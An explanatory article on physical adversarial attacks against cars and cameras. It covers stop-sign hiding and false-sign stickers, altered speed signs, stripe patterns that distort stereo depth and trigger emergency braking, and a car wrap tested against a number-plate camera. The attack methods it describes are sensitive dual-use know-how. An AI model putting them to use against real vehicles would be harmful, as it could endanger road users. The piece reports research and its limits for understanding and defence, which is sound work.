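The stricter measure also reverses which of two attacks looks more effective. Zhao and colleagues designed one attack to hide stop signs and another to create false ones. On the network the attacks were built for, the hiding attack worked on about three times as many frames as the other. But over a whole approach, Wang's group estimates a 45.1% chance of hiding a sign and an 87.6% chance of creating a false one. On other networks, the estimates are 12.4% and 64.2%. Zhao's group also introduced a refinement to make false signs work at more distances. It improved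 the average over frames by 22%, but for a car that remembers the signs it detects, it raises the estimated success over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

These figures come from the formulas and research networks. Wang's group did not try to make the four cars detect false signs, so their study doesn't show how easy that is on a commercial product.

Spatial memorisation can't fully explain the failures either. One of the four cars no longer had the sign in memory 20 seconds after the researchers hid it, the shortest wait they tried, yet all six attacks on it failed. The only car that the attacks fooled did have spatial memorisation, so two of the stickers must have hidden the stop sign throughout an approach of about 20 seconds. The researchers don't know why that car was so vulnerable, but they suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may be using an older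 network.

Maps probably did not affect the results. A car that checks a map could display a stop sign that its camera missed, but the test signs stood temporarily on a roof, where no map would list them. For 12 of the 13 brands that advertise sign recognition, including all those tested, the researchers also found no evidence that the system uses anything but a camera.

Memory changes which attack is harder for a defender to stop, because a defence against false signs must work every time, while one against hiding has to work only once during the approach.

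### An earlier success on one car

Five years before the rooftop tests, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a car electronics supplier, altered speed limit signs so that a production car would read a different limit. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that the signs fooled the car consistently as it drove past, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

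The researchers could see only the car's final output, so they designed the signs on their own classifiers, which they had trained on eight categories of German speed signs. They used expectation over transformation, with a new batch of random viewpoints, sizes and brightness levels at every step. Before starting, they guessed that fewer than 5% of their signs would transfer to a system they knew nothing about, so they adjusted the attack to favour transfer.

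The perturbations had to be fairly strong to survive resizing and printing. The team kept them within the sign and restricted them to shades of grey, because a speed limit sign is mostly black digits on white and any other colour would stand out. The result looks a little like wear or sun damage. The team controlled their size with a penalty, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, instead of a fixed epsilon.

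This result is compatible with the later one. Morgulis and colleagues worked on a single car and made it misread one speed limit as another, while Wang's group tried to stop cars from detecting signs. Wang and colleagues point out that for a misread sign, the effect of memory depends on whether a new reading replaces the old one. An attack on a speed limit sign has to work at close range, just before the car passes, if the new reading replaces the old one, and from far away if the first reading counts.

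### Stripes that confuse a pair of cameras

Adding a sensor doesn't always make a product harder to fool. Many robots and some vehicles estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it shifts sideways between them, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones.

A repeating pattern makes the match ambiguous. Suppose that, for a particular camera, the distance in metres is 84 divided by the shift in pixels. An object 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If its surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 8 or 16 pixels matches just as well, so the software may place the object at 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

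In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to control the distance a system reports. They tested the attack on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light), and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

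Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tried the attack on a vehicle. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car at a closed test site, and the perception system behind the car judged part of it to be closer than it was. They report that half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework, and that the attack also worked in simulation at up to 40 kilometres an hour.

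The attack needs no gradients and no neural network, because it targets the geometry of matching two pictures. An epsilon-ball around a clean photograph is barely relevant to it. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the same error can happen without an attacker, and the university gives the stripes of a fence as an example.

Not every repeating pattern works. *DepthVanish* (2025), an earlier paper on stereo attacks, tested a simply repeated pattern on a patch 7 metres from the camera, and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres. It then optimised the intervals within the pattern to fix this. Bhupathiraju's group says the weakness arises from how cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. The spacing of the stripes may therefore have to suit the camera, which could explain the different results.

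Existing defences did not stop the Florida attack. The team proposes checking how similar the competing matches are and suppressing the estimate when several are almost equally good. The University of Florida account includes no response from the camera makers.

### A patterned car and a number-plate camera

The other prominent demonstration of 2026 came from outside academic research. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, runs noRecognition, a project that generates patterns to stop surveillance software from recognising people and vehicles. In August, he and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns and drove it past a Flock Safety camera, which logs passing vehicles and reads their number plates.

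The first reports were favourable. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." Bitdefender, a security company, wrote that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, though the wheels had been a challenge.

Carscoops (2026) published a fuller account in September. When the car had no wrap, the camera's software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says the software saves a picture only when confidence is above 75%, so the pattern had to lower it by at least about 15 points. When only the bodywork was covered, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

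Carscoops mentions no test with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, so hiding the windows may have mattered as much as the pattern. Ordinary make-up similarly accounts for part of the effect of adversarial make-up on face recognition. The demonstration also involved only one car and one camera, and Carscoops reports no response from Flock.

Swearingen's laboratory results show how hard it is to attack an unknown model. TechSpot reports that, after about 31 million digital tests, his system has produced patterns that defeat each of the 11 open-source detectors he tried. But he told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others, and that he is still looking for one that works on many at once.

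### Use outside research

Wang's group, the university's account of the stereo attack, and the reports by TechSpot and Carscoops don't describe any confirmed malicious use of an adversarial pattern outside research. Such an attack could still have happened without being recognized. If a sticker made a car miss a stop sign, the failure might look like an ordinary error afterwards, and investigators would have to suspect the sticker before they tested it.

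People use such patterns to try to avoid surveillance. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes members of the public testing methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns against Flock's cameras, and several companies sell clothing that they say confuses face recognition. *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that most of this clothing is probably security theatre, because buyers have no reason to trust it without serious testing.
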